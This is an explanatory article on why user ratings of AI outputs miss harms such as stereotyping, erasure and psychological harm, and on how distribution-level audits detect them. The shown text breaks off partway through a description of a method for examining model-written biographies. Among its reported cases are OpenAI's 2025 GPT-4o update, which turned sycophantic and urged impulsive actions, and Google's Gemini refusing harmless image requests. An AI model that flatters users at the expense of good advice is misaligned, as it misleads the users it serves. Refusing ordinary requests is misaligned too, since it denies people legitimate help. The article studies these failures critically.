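# Why user ratings of AI outputs miss harms, and how those harms can be detected

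## What do user ratings of AI outputs measure, and which harms are in question?

Companies that build generative AI systems commonly ask users whether the text, images and other media these systems produce are any good. A user rating is any judgement of an output that a company or researcher collects from its user, such as a score out of five, a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two answers. Ratings are cheap to collect and come from real use, but they can miss harm because people sometimes approve of harmful outputs.

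Suppose a user asks an image generator for a picture of a chief executive and gets a realistic image of a man in a dark suit. The user rates it accurate, which is reasonable because most real chief executives are men. Women made up 31% of US chief executives in the 2023 labour statistics that Gupta and Brown (2026) use as a benchmark in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. But the same generator may draw a man nearly every time anyone asks, and the user can't tell that from one picture. Gupta and Brown made 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Their software classed 76% of all the images as showing men, and 58% of the images for ten occupations that women have historically dominated. The direction of the skew can differ between generators. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that, given prompts as simple as "a person", GPT Image 1.5 mostly drew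 men and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image mostly drew women.

### How companies collect ratings and what they do with them

Researchers tend to show people an output and ask them to rate how accurate or satisfying it is on a scale from 1 to 5. The accuracy question measures perceived accuracy, meaning how correct or true to life an output seems to the person rating it, whether or not it is.

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback, most commonly with a thumbs up or down. Few people give ratings; in one coding assistant, users rated about 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). Those who do may be mostly pleased. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, reports that 76%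 of ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73% in November, but cautions that people who rate are a self-selected group.

A side-by-side comparison shows users two answers to the same request and records which one they choose. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version of the model to a small share of its users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices and usage with those of people on the old version. The company can do this without asking users anything. Judging a model by how much users like, accept or return to its outputs is called satisfaction-based evaluation.

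OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses the results in both release decisions and training. Before a release, it runs a small A/B test. During training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked the model, and OpenAI released the update. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of good advice.

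Thumbs ratings can also mislead because of when users give them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot in production, describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs up. Users often gave no thumbs up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and waited for the final answer, so the models came to score long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which rewarded flattery. The team used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses and did not train directly on them.

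### Representational and psychological harm

Representational harm comes from the way a system depicts a social group. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition in which a system causes this harm by showing some groups in a worse light than others, demeaning them, or failing to acknowledge that they exist. Researchers usually call these stereotyping, demeaning and erasure.

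In the *Going PLACES* project (2026), people in the Global South probed image generators for failures. A participant from Karnataka, in southern India, reported that the prompt "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies, which the project classes as regional stereotyping. The most frequent demeaning content was socioeconomic bias in how generators depict places, such as making ordinary streets look poor. The most common failure overall was erasure, in which generators replaced objects specific to a region with the nearest Western equivalent. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) would call that the loss of a group's distinctiveness, which it distinguishes from never showing the group at all.

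These categories overlap. The picture of the North Indian bride both stereotypes Indian weddings and erases southern ones, and *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) treats erasure as an extreme form of stereotyping. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) makes a distinction that matters more for measurement, between what a system does, such as producing a stereotype, and the effect this has in the world, such as somebody thinking less of a group. On their account the harm is the effect. A rating of the picture records only what the user thought of it, not what the system did or the effect that had.

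Psychological harm is damage to a person's beliefs, judgement, mood, relationships or independence. For example, a user who suspects a colleague of plotting against them might describe a few ambiguous remarks to a chatbot, which agrees that the signs are there. The user becomes more certain and angrier, stops speaking to the colleague, and gives the conversation a thumbs up because the chatbot was so understanding. OpenAI reported similar behaviour in its April 2025 update, which validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it named emotional over-reliance as a further risk. The person harmed in these cases is usually the one giving the rating, whereas representational harm often affects somebody else.

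### Accuracy, satisfaction and harmlessness

Whether ratings can replace a test of harm depends on their construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale, for example, is a valid measure of weight but a poor one of health. Specialised tests can have the same problem. Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners, one of whom had examined a dataset meant to expose gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of its samples merely contained words about gender.

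*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes a directed evaluation as a series of steps: choose a target, such as a risk of harm, turn it into something observable, measure that, and judge the result against a standard. User ratings fail at the second step, because a company that wants to know whether its outputs are accurate or harmless instead measures whether people were pleased with them.

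Even accuracy and satisfaction can be far apart, as an experiment on refusals shows. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with an AI's responses. The questions concerned everyday matters such as health, law and money, and for each one the researchers had prepared a genuine answer, an invented one and a refusal. One question was whether US lawyers may lie for their clients. The genuine answer was no, and the invented one was that they may bend the truth.

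The researchers divided participants among five conditions. One group saw nine genuine and nine invented answers. Two groups saw eight of each and two refusals, and two saw seven of each and four refusals. In each pair, one group got only "I'm unable to answer that question" as a refusal, and the other also got a short reason, such as conflicting information.

Participants could tell genuine answers from invented ones to some degree. They rated genuine answers about 3.9 out of 5 for accuracy and invented ones about 3.1, which is still above the middle of the scale. For satisfaction, they rated genuine answers about 3.8, invented answers about 3.0, and refusals between 1.2 and 1.9. They were therefore more satisfied with invented answers, which they had rated less accurate than genuine ones, than with honest refusals. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.2 to 1.9 when refusals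 were rare, but made no reliable difference when they were frequent.

Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.38 among people who saw no refusals and 3.21 among those who saw two refusals with reasons. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but a company using that average to decide which system to release would pick the one that gave nine false answers over the one that gave eight. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants to evaluate the system as a whole, the five conditions did not differ, so the result also depends on which satisfaction question a company asks. The setting was artificial, since the researchers instructed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce the false answers and participants had no stake in the questions. Nobody rated refusals for accuracy, either. These limitations matter little for the main finding here, which concerns how the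 same people scored the same answers on two scales.

Harmlessness is different from both accuracy and user satisfaction. The picture of the chief executive is accurate enough and satisfying, but it adds to a stereotype. A wrong date for a minor battle is inaccurate but harms nobody. A refusal usually leaves people dissatisfied and often does no harm, though refusing someone who urgently needs help may harm them a great deal.

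### Why harmful outputs draw no complaint

Crossing the user's reaction with the effect of the output gives four cases.

| | The output does harm | The output does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The user objects** | The rating flags a harm | The rating flags some other fault, such as an ugly picture or an unwelcome refusal |
| **The user does not object** | The rating looks like a success | The rating is a success |

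Ratings cannot identify the outputs in the lower-left cell, because they look the same in the data as those to its right. Better analysis of the ratings will not separate them. Let *h* be the share of outputs that do harm, *d* the share of harmful outputs that users object to, and *f* the share of harmless outputs that users object to. The complaint rate is then *hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*, and the company observes only this total. Suppose *h* is 10%, *d* is 20% and *f* is 5%, so users complain about 6.5% of outputs. Then an update makes the model more charming, which raises *h* to 15% and lowers *d* to 5%, while *f* stays the same. Complaints fall to 5% of outputs, so the update looks like an improvement.

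The real value of *d* is unknown, but there is evidence about the wider category of conversations in which the AI failed the user in some way. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), an AI model classified 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found failures in 63% of them. Of these failures, 79% were silent, meaning the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the problem was plain, and the rest were mixed. Part of the silence is an artefact, because in most of the conversations the user sent one message and left. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were silent. Newer models failed far less often on a sample of the same requests. Most of their failures were still silent, but the sample contained only single-message exchanges, so users had no chance to complain. Most of the failures in the study were presumably harmless, but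 the finding that the absence of a complaint is weak evidence of success applies to harms too.

Users stay silent about harm for three reasons. One is that they do not notice it. Potts and Sudhof describe a common pattern in which the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Erasure is also hard to notice, because it often consists of a lack of representation, as Corvi and colleagues point out in a passage quoted in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026). For example, most viewers would not notice that a bride from Karnataka is missing.

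Other users notice but do not mind. They may see that the executive is a man and think that this is what executives look like, or know that a chatbot is flattering them and enjoy it. Unrecognised harm is harm that the affected person either does not notice or does not regard as harm. Researchers disagree about whether effects that people notice but do not regard as harmful should count as harm.

Sometimes the output harms someone other than the user. A stereotype in the slide deck can harm people in the audience, some of whom might have hoped to run a company. They may recognise it at once, but only the person who made the slides is asked for a rating. Teaching users to look harder might help them notice harms they overlook, but the ratings would still leave out everyone else affected.

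Because of their design, feedback forms miss some objections that users would gladly make. Frik and colleagues found that multiple-choice forms always offered categories for quality, such as relevance or accuracy, but only sometimes offered harm, bias or offensive content. They also watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. In a scenario they considered serious, some users skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which they took for a simple vote, and looked for a way to report the problem. A company could fix this with a better form, but could not fix the three kinds of silence that way.

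### What user ratings do well

Ratings still have value. They arrive continuously and at low cost from people doing real tasks, whereas Frik and colleagues note that audits are too slow and expensive to run all the time. Even when writing about an update that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped make worse, OpenAI held that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Complaints seem most dependable where users can check the result. In the conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can see whether the code runs.

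Users' objections can also contain information that a model lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected complaints that people had typed during real conversations and kept those that would apply to anyone asking the same question. They then had two models revise the faulty responses with and without the complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. Those percentages are rough, because human judgments agreed only weakly with the automated scoring of the real conversations. Agreement was high in a more controlled test, where the researchers planted the errors themselves. In that test, the complaint raised the share fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller.

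In some real cases, only the revision made with the complaint solved the problem. A strong AI judge compared the two revisions in these cases without seeing the complaint, and it preferred the one that worked 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

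## What are people judging when they call an output accurate?

Someone who rates a picture of a chief executive for accuracy is usually comparing it with their own idea of what chief executives look like, not with a particular person. That idea comes from news photographs, films and perhaps a few chief executives they have met. If it is a stereotype, a stereotyped picture will score well because it is stereotyped. The score is therefore evidence of what chief executives actually look like only to the extent that the rater's idea is correct.

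### Image search and occupational stereotypes

Researchers first measured this with image search, years before image generators were common. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) reports four studies with US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

The researchers first compared the gender balance in image search results with that of the workforce. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations, and three workers labelled the gender of the people in each image. They dropped occupations with unclear labels or unsuitable pictures (a search for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines), which left 45. For these, the results were fairly close to US labour statistics but showed slightly too few women. In an evenly split occupation, about 45% of the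 images would show women. There was weaker evidence that the results exaggerated the majority gender's share.

A few occupations were much further off. The University of Washington's summary of the research reports that women made up 11% of the people in images of chief executives but 27% of US chief executives at the time, and 25% of the people in images of authors but 56% of authors. But for nearly half of the occupations, the two figures were within five percentage points of each other. *An Image of Society* (2021) repeated the comparison with 2020 workforce data and found little improvement.

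Raters also judged pictures of an occupation's majority gender to be more professional, competent and trustworthy than pictures of the minority gender. Some of the minority-gender pictures deserved their lower scores, since many of the "female construction workers" were models in skimpy costumes, but the raters' prejudices may have contributed too. Kay and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, so they controlled for these scores in their next study, of user ratings.

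In that study, each participant saw one artificial page of eight image results per occupation, and the mix of men and women varied from page to page. Participants picked an image for an imaginary business presentation and rated from 1 to 5 how well the results matched the search term. They gave higher ratings to pages with more images of the occupation's majority gender, and they also tended to pick images of that gender. The published coefficients imply that the odds of picking a man's picture were about twice as high in an occupation that was 90% male as in one that was 10% male, if the pictures looked equally professional, attractive and so on. Male and female participants chose in much the same way, and neither men's nor women's pictures were favored overall.

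Finally, Kay and colleagues tested whether search results change people's beliefs. Participants estimated the percentage of women in various occupations, waited two weeks, saw a manipulated page of search results and estimated again. Their first estimates were good: labour statistics accounted for about 72% of the variation in them. In a model of the later estimates, the earlier estimate had a weight of 0.80 and the share of women on the manipulated page had a weight of 0.07.

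That weight is the source of the study's best-known finding, that search results determined about 7% of a person's later opinion. The later estimate would rise by seven percentage points only if a page of eight women replaced a page of eight men. Going from one woman in eight to four in eight would raise it by less than three points.

The paper does not report how many people took part in the studies of ratings and beliefs, although its statistics suggest at least 200 pairs of before-and-after estimates. Participants gave their second estimate immediately after seeing the page, so we don't know how long the shift lasted or whether repeated exposure would have enlarged it. The researchers also did not compare each participant's ratings with that participant's own beliefs. They found that ratings followed the labour statistics and inferred that people prefer pictures that match their mental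 image of a job.

### The gender shares people want to see

In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) measured both the belief and the preference. Their 719 participants were representative of the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each answered 15 questions such as "How many out of 10 firefighters are men?" Six were about the gender of chief executives, firefighters, nurses, "kindergartners" (which participants evidently took to mean kindergarten teachers), thieves and terrorists. The other nine, on topics such as depression, were included to disguise the study's purpose.

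The researchers then assigned each participant to one of the six categories, with about 120 people in each, and showed them 11 AI-generated images, each of ten people. The number of women in the images went from zero to ten for half of the participants and from ten to zero for the rest. Participants chose the mix they found appropriate.

On average, participants wanted roughly the gender mix they believed existed. For firefighters, kindergarten teachers and thieves, the preferred and believed shares did not differ significantly. For chief executives, nurses and terrorists, participants preferred a mix somewhat closer to half and half, but still clearly leaning toward the gender they believed was the majority. The table gives the believed share of men and the percentage of participants who made each choice. The "typical gender" is the majority gender in the category. The rows do not add up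 to 100 because they leave out participants who did not think that gender was the majority.

| Category | Believed share of men | Same mix as believed | Between belief and parity | More of the typical gender than believed | Parity | Typical gender in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 80% | 18% | 43% | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| Firefighter | 82% | 32% | 14% | 37% | 4% | 10% |
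| Nurse | 24% | 26% | 29% | 18% | 9% | 12% |
| Kindergarten teacher | 21% | 30% | 21% | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| Terrorist | 85% | 24% | 23% | 32% | 3% | 13% |
| Thief | 73% | 26% | 14% | 31% | 4% | 12% |

Across all categories, 26% of participants chose exactly the share they had stated earlier, and only 5% chose parity. The 26% probably underestimates how many participants meant to match their stated belief. About half of all participants chose a mix on the same side of parity as their belief but didn't match it exactly. Two thirds of these were off by one person out of ten, perhaps because they had forgotten one answer among 15.

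Another 14% wanted to see only the typical gender, although they knew the category included both. Richter and colleagues suggest that these people wanted a typical example rather than a cross-section. Some may have been off by only one person, since the group includes anyone who believed that nine in ten firefighters were men and chose the picture with ten men. But if Richter and colleagues are right about even part of the group, some users would prefer a generator that exaggerates a skew they already know about.

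Women's preferences were much like men's, even for occupations in which women are a minority. Scores on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes made no clear difference either. In the regressions, only the share people believed was real predicted the share they preferred. When the believed share was ten percentage points higher, the preferred share was seven points higher, or about five after controlling for the type of category. A company could not have changed these results much by balancing its raters by gender.

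Sexism did matter in an earlier experiment that asked a different question. Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, showed 280 people in the UK, the US and India grids of nine search images and asked them to guess what the images represented. They then revealed the search term and asked how objective the results were. Only 70 people judged the results for "smart person", which mostly showed men, to be less than objective, compared with 28 for pictures of hot-air balloons. People who scored high on benevolent sexism, a positive but traditional view of women, were less likely to call the "smart person" results biased. Participants who correctly guessed "smart person" had higher sexism scores on average, as one would expect if people compare images with their own idea of who is smart. Sexist attitudes may therefore affect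 whether someone notices a skew without affecting the mix they ask for, though the two studies used different measures of sexism.

Richter and colleagues asked which mix was "appropriate", which is not quite the same as asking which was accurate. Each picture also showed ten people, so participants could see the proportions at a glance, which a user looking at a single portrait cannot do. And people's beliefs about reality can be wrong. Participants thought that about 20% of chief executives were women, compared with 31% in the 2023 labour statistics. Their preferred share, about 34%, happened to be closer. But Richter and colleagues give a figure of about 10% for the 500 largest US companies, so the correct answer depends on which chief executives people have in mind when they read "CEO". A later section discusses the separate question of whether a generator should match reality at all.

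### How images change beliefs

If people judge images by their beliefs, the source of those beliefs matters. Several experiments since 2015 have found that images can change those beliefs.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, showed people in the United States six AI-generated faces of workers in one occupation, such as accountants, and then asked what percentage of US workers in that occupation are men. People who saw six men gave higher estimates than a comparison group that saw no pictures, and people who saw three men and three women gave lower estimates than that group. Telling participants that the pictures came from an AI rather than an artist made no significant difference. However, participants had to note the gender of each face before giving their estimate, which may have made the effect larger than it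 would be for someone glancing at the same faces on a slide.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked a less direct question. Stable Diffusion drew White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers, although only 44% of US financial managers are men of any race. In an experiment with 100 people, participants repeatedly viewed photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterward. Among controls, who saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

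Images found through ordinary web searches can have this effect too. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked 423 people to search Google for either pictures or written descriptions of 22 occupations, and to say which gender they associated with each. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. On a scale from −1 for female to 1 for male, people who searched for pictures reported associations that were on average 0.06 stronger than those of either other group. For "model", the average rating was −0.62 after picture searches and −0.32 after text searches. Three days later, only the picture group showed more implicit bias than the controls on a reaction-time test, but the researchers treat the results of that test as only suggestive.

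Images probably have more influence when people know little about a subject. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, used professions that few Americans have heard of, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). In one experiment, 130 participants saw nine men and one woman for some professions and equal numbers of men and women for others. They then named a woman as the more likely member of the profession 31% of the time after seeing mostly men and 58% of the time after seeing equal numbers. They were also more likely to choose a woman for a job after seeing equal numbers, and the change in their idea of a typical worker accounted for about two thirds of that effect. These differences are far larger than those that Kay and colleagues found for familiar occupations. A user who rates the accuracy of images of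 an unfamiliar occupation may be comparing them with little more than the last set they saw.

Pictures can also affect judgements unrelated to who does which job. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), participants gave lower scores for hireability and trustworthiness after seeing attractive AI-generated faces than after seeing unretouched photographs. The AI-generated faces had this worse effect even though people had rated them as more attractive than photographs.

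Users may not know how large such influence is, which would make it hard to allow for when they rate an output. Glickman and Sharot had 120 people estimate what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, alongside an accurate algorithm, a biased one and an erratic one. The biased algorithm made people's estimates worse by about as much as the accurate one made them better, but participants reported that the accurate one had influenced them much more.

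### The feedback loop between outputs and beliefs

Together, these findings suggest a loop in which outputs shift users' beliefs, and users then rate the next outputs against those shifted beliefs. Suppose a user knows that women make up 30% of an occupation, and an image generator shows women 10% of the time. Suppose also that the user's belief after each batch of images is a weighted average, with 7% of the weight on the images, as in the study by Kay and colleagues, and 93% on the previous belief.

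1. Before seeing any images, the user believes that 30% of the workers are women, so the generator is 20 points off.
2. After one batch, the user's belief falls to 28.6%. The generator now seems 18.6 points off, although it has not changed.
3. If this continues, the gap after *n* batches is 20 × 0.93ⁿ points. After ten batches it is 9.7 points, and the user believes that about 20% of the workers are women.
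4. The company sees accuracy ratings rise. If it then adjusts the generator to show what users consider accurate, it will aim for 20% women instead of 30%.

In reality, users also meet people and read the news, which would pull their beliefs back towards 30%. If that pull were three times as strong as the images', their beliefs would settle at 25%. The loop would then lower the standard but not eliminate it, and would do the most damage where people have no other source of information.

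Experiments support the claim that a single exposure shifts beliefs, at least in the short term. The evidence that beliefs affect ratings is weaker. Richter and colleagues found that people who believe in different proportions also prefer different proportions, but they did not change anyone's beliefs and then collect new ratings. They leave feedback between images and expectations to future research. The steady accumulation over ten batches is an assumption, and so is the idea that a company would tune the gender mix of its images to accuracy ratings. Companies do train chatbots on user ratings, as OpenAI did for its 2025 update.

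Glickman and Sharot came closest to testing a whole loop, with a task that had nothing to do with gender. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65% of the groups as sad. Fifty new people then did the task and saw the network's answer after giving their own. Their first answers went from 50% "sad" before they saw any of the network's answers to 61% in the last block of trials. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the network's, the bias did not grow.

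The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a three-point bias added, it reproduced the three points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it output "sad" every time, since the bias was the only thing it could learn. User ratings are inconsistent too, so a model trained on them might exaggerate people's preferences in the same way, though the experiment did not test this. The researchers also stopped after one round, without training a new network on the second group's answers.

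### When complaints about accuracy are right

People can also notice real errors by comparing an output with what they already believe about the world. In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that could generate images of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing images that were plainly wrong. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the fact that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and apologised.

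Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see people of only one ethnicity. It had not accounted for requests where a range would be wrong, such as requests for people in a particular historical period. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

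The complaints were effective because users knew what German soldiers of the Second World War looked like, and one picture was enough to show the mistake. The mistake also stood out because it went against their expectations. A generator that draws nearly every financial manager as a White man is inaccurate too, but no single picture shows this, and many people expect a financial manager to be a White man.

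Even in this case, the failure became known only after the release. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch processes and "robust evals and red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Such tests can find an anachronistic soldier before users do, because testers can check the image against the historical record. For a request as general as "a football player", Google would first have to decide what mix of people counts as correct.

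## Why can ratings of single outputs miss a harmful pattern?

Many stereotypes and much erasure are patterns across outputs. A user who rates one picture of a football player can't see, or object to, the mix of people the generator depicts as football players. If a generator leaves a group out altogether, users have no pictures of its members to rate.

### A worked example

Suppose women make up 30% of the workers in an occupation. A balanced model draws women 30% of the time, and a skewed model only 5%. Each user asks for one picture and rates its accuracy. Every picture of a man is plausible, because most of the workers are men.

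Let *m* be the average score for pictures of men and *w* the average for pictures of women. The balanced model averages 0.7*m* + 0.3*w* and the skewed model 0.95*m* + 0.05*w*, a difference of 0.25(*m* − *w*). If pictures of men and women score equally on average, the two models' averages are identical. If pictures of men average 4.2 and pictures of women 4.0, the balanced model averages 4.14 and the skewed model 4.19. The second case may be more realistic, since the raters of image search results preferred pages with more of the majority gender. If individual scores typically vary by about a point, a company would need more than 6,000 ratings of each model to detect this 0.05-point difference reliably, and it would then conclude that the skewed model was slightly better.

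Looking at several pictures helps somewhat. A set of ten pictures contains no women 60% of the time with the skewed model (0.95¹⁰) and 3% of the time with the balanced one (0.7¹⁰). A user who counts and knows the true share would therefore have good reason to suspect a model that produced ten men in a row. But the other 40% of the skewed model's sets include at least one woman, so nothing seems to be missing. Small sets also cause false alarms. If someone checked ten pictures for each of 20 such occupations, even the balanced model would have a 44% chance of producing at least one set with no women.

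With 200 pictures, the company can tell the two models apart with little doubt. The balanced model should produce about 60 women, usually between 47 and 73, while the skewed model should produce about 10. The probability that a balanced model would produce 10 or fewer is far below one in a trillion. The company can run this test on the pictures alone, without any ratings.

### How a distribution-level audit works

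A distribution-level audit is a test that examines many outputs together to find patterns no single output shows. It has five steps.

1. **Choose prompts that name no group.** Gupta and Brown used five phrasings for each occupation, such as "a photo of a firefighter" and "a headshot of a firefighter". A request for a female firefighter would test whether the model follows instructions, not whom it draws by default.
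2. **Sample.** The same prompt produces a different picture each time, so the auditor has to repeat it. Gupta and Brown made 100 images per occupation with each model, which gives a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri ran each of four prompts 400 times on each generator.
3. **Label.** A person or a program records the apparent gender, skin tone or other attribute of whoever appears in each output.
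4. **Pick a comparison standard.** This is the share that the auditor thinks each group should have.
5. **Test the difference.** The auditor works out how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. An audit that makes many comparisons will find some large gaps by luck, so it needs a correction for their number.

Chance can mislead auditors too. Gupta and Brown conclude that newer models are more sensitive to wording. They made only 20 images per phrasing and report that the share of men varied between phrasings, with an average standard deviation of 10 to 13 points depending on the model. But if a model shows men and women equally often in an occupation, the share of men in samples of 20 would have a standard deviation of about 11 points even if the wording had no effect.

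An audit also needs a rule for passing. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on image generators and found that audits commonly measure the distance from an ideal without saying how much distance is acceptable. The rule affects how many images an audit needs. Two hundred images easily expose the skewed model in the example, but they leave a margin of error of about six percentage points around a share of 30%, which is too wide to establish that a model is within five points of the target.

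### Labelling people by appearance

Labelling is a weak step in many image audits. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a program that classed each face as a man's or a woman's. One of them checked 50 images by eye and agreed with the program on 48. With so small a sample, the true error rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%. The program was trained mainly on photographs of real people, and the researchers ran it in a mode that returns a label even when it finds no face. If it tends to class unclear figures as men, it exaggerated the skew towards men, perhaps especially for firefighters in helmets. Errors on this scale could not make a balanced set look 76% male, but they could matter in the 16 of 80 combinations of occupation and model where the split was close to even.

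Classifiers can also make more errors on some groups than on others. Balestri describes an earlier audit of commercial gender classifiers, which were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong more than 30% of the time on darker-skinned women. An auditor relying on such a classifier could miscount the group most likely to be missing. Skin tone is also hard to measure, because lighting can shift a face by more than one step on the Monk scale, a standard set of ten shades, so Balestri corrected the colours of each image first. More than 96% of the people drawn by both generators came out as white.

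A generated person has no gender identity for a labeling program to get wrong, so an audit can only measure how viewers would probably read the person's gender. Appearance is a reasonable guide to that. But if the program has only two gender labels, auditors can't use it to find out whether the generator ever draws people who look like neither. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* cites the lack of image labels for non-binary people as a common example of erasure, so an audit that uses only two labels can repeat the omission it is meant to detect.

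### How the standard changes the verdict

Smith and colleagues sort the standards into three families. Demographic parity gives every group an equal share, whatever the real numbers are. Proportional representation matches the shares to real ones, usually from labour statistics. Performance parity requires equal quality across groups, for example that pictures of female surgeons be as sharp and as faithful to the prompt as pictures of male surgeons.

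The first two can give opposite verdicts on the same images, as these results from Gupta and Brown show.

| Occupation and model | Women in US labour statistics | Women in images | Against labour statistics | Against parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist, all four models | 48% | 1–18% | Far too few | Far too few |
| Pilot, three older models | 9% | 12–20% | Slightly too many | Far too few |
| Construction worker, all four models | 4% | 0–3% | About right | Far too few |
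| Nurse, all four models | 87% | 58–65% | Too few | Slightly too many |
| Social worker, newest model | 82% | 55% | Far too few | About right |

Even with labour statistics, an auditor has to decide which workers to count. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (about 29% of US janitors are women) or a housekeeper (89%). "Scientist" covers physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%). Gupta and Brown say these ambiguities do not change the direction of their findings. But if a model takes "scientist" to mean physicist, the best result of 18% is close to the actual share of women.

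A model's outputs can also be compared with its training data. In a study that Smith and colleagues cite, women appeared in about 10% of a generator's pictures of engineers but made up 25% of the engineers in its training data, so the generator had exaggerated the skew in the data. This comparison is useful for finding the cause of a problem, but it doesn't establish what the right share would be.

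Pictures that match labour statistics do not mislead anyone about who does a job today, but they carry over whatever discrimination shaped the workforce, and US figures may be wrong for users elsewhere. Parity avoids both problems, but a user who sees equal numbers of male and female firefighters could conclude that firefighting is no longer mostly male. Smith and colleagues complain that automated audits often adopt parity without justifying it. A company could instead aim for the mix users want, but users mostly want the proportions they believe are real, so the company would adopt their mistakes about those proportions.

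*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that lets users choose how groups are represented in its outputs, whether in equal shares, in the proportions of a region or in a mix of their own. A language model then rewrites the prompt into versions that name each group. Most people will never use such a setting, so the developer still has to pick a default.

A text generator can miss both standards and still follow a stereotype. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten language models to begin a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred the character's gender from the name. Most models gave women the leading role in 65% to 80% of stories or more, which is too many by either standard. Yet when the researchers ranked the occupations from most female to most male, the ranking for all ten models was closer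 to people's stereotypes, as measured in a 2003 survey, than to labour statistics.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Gemma 2 27B's ranking of jobs had a tau of 0.72 with the stereotypes and 0.62 with the statistics. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.57 and 0.54, a small difference. Labour statistics combine some jobs that the survey kept separate, such as writer and author, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the high agreement with stereotypes means the models had added women to most occupations without much changing which jobs seemed more female than others.

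### Who appears and how the model describes them

Counting the women in a model's outputs doesn't show how the model describes them. *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for examining those descriptions, GAS(P), and applies it to three older language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B.

1. The researchers asked for biographies and fictional profiles of people in 63 occupations. Some prompts did not mention gender, and others asked for a woman, a man or a non-binary person.
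2. When the prompt had not mentioned gender, a program inferred it from pronouns and titles such as "Ms." and discarded unclear cases.
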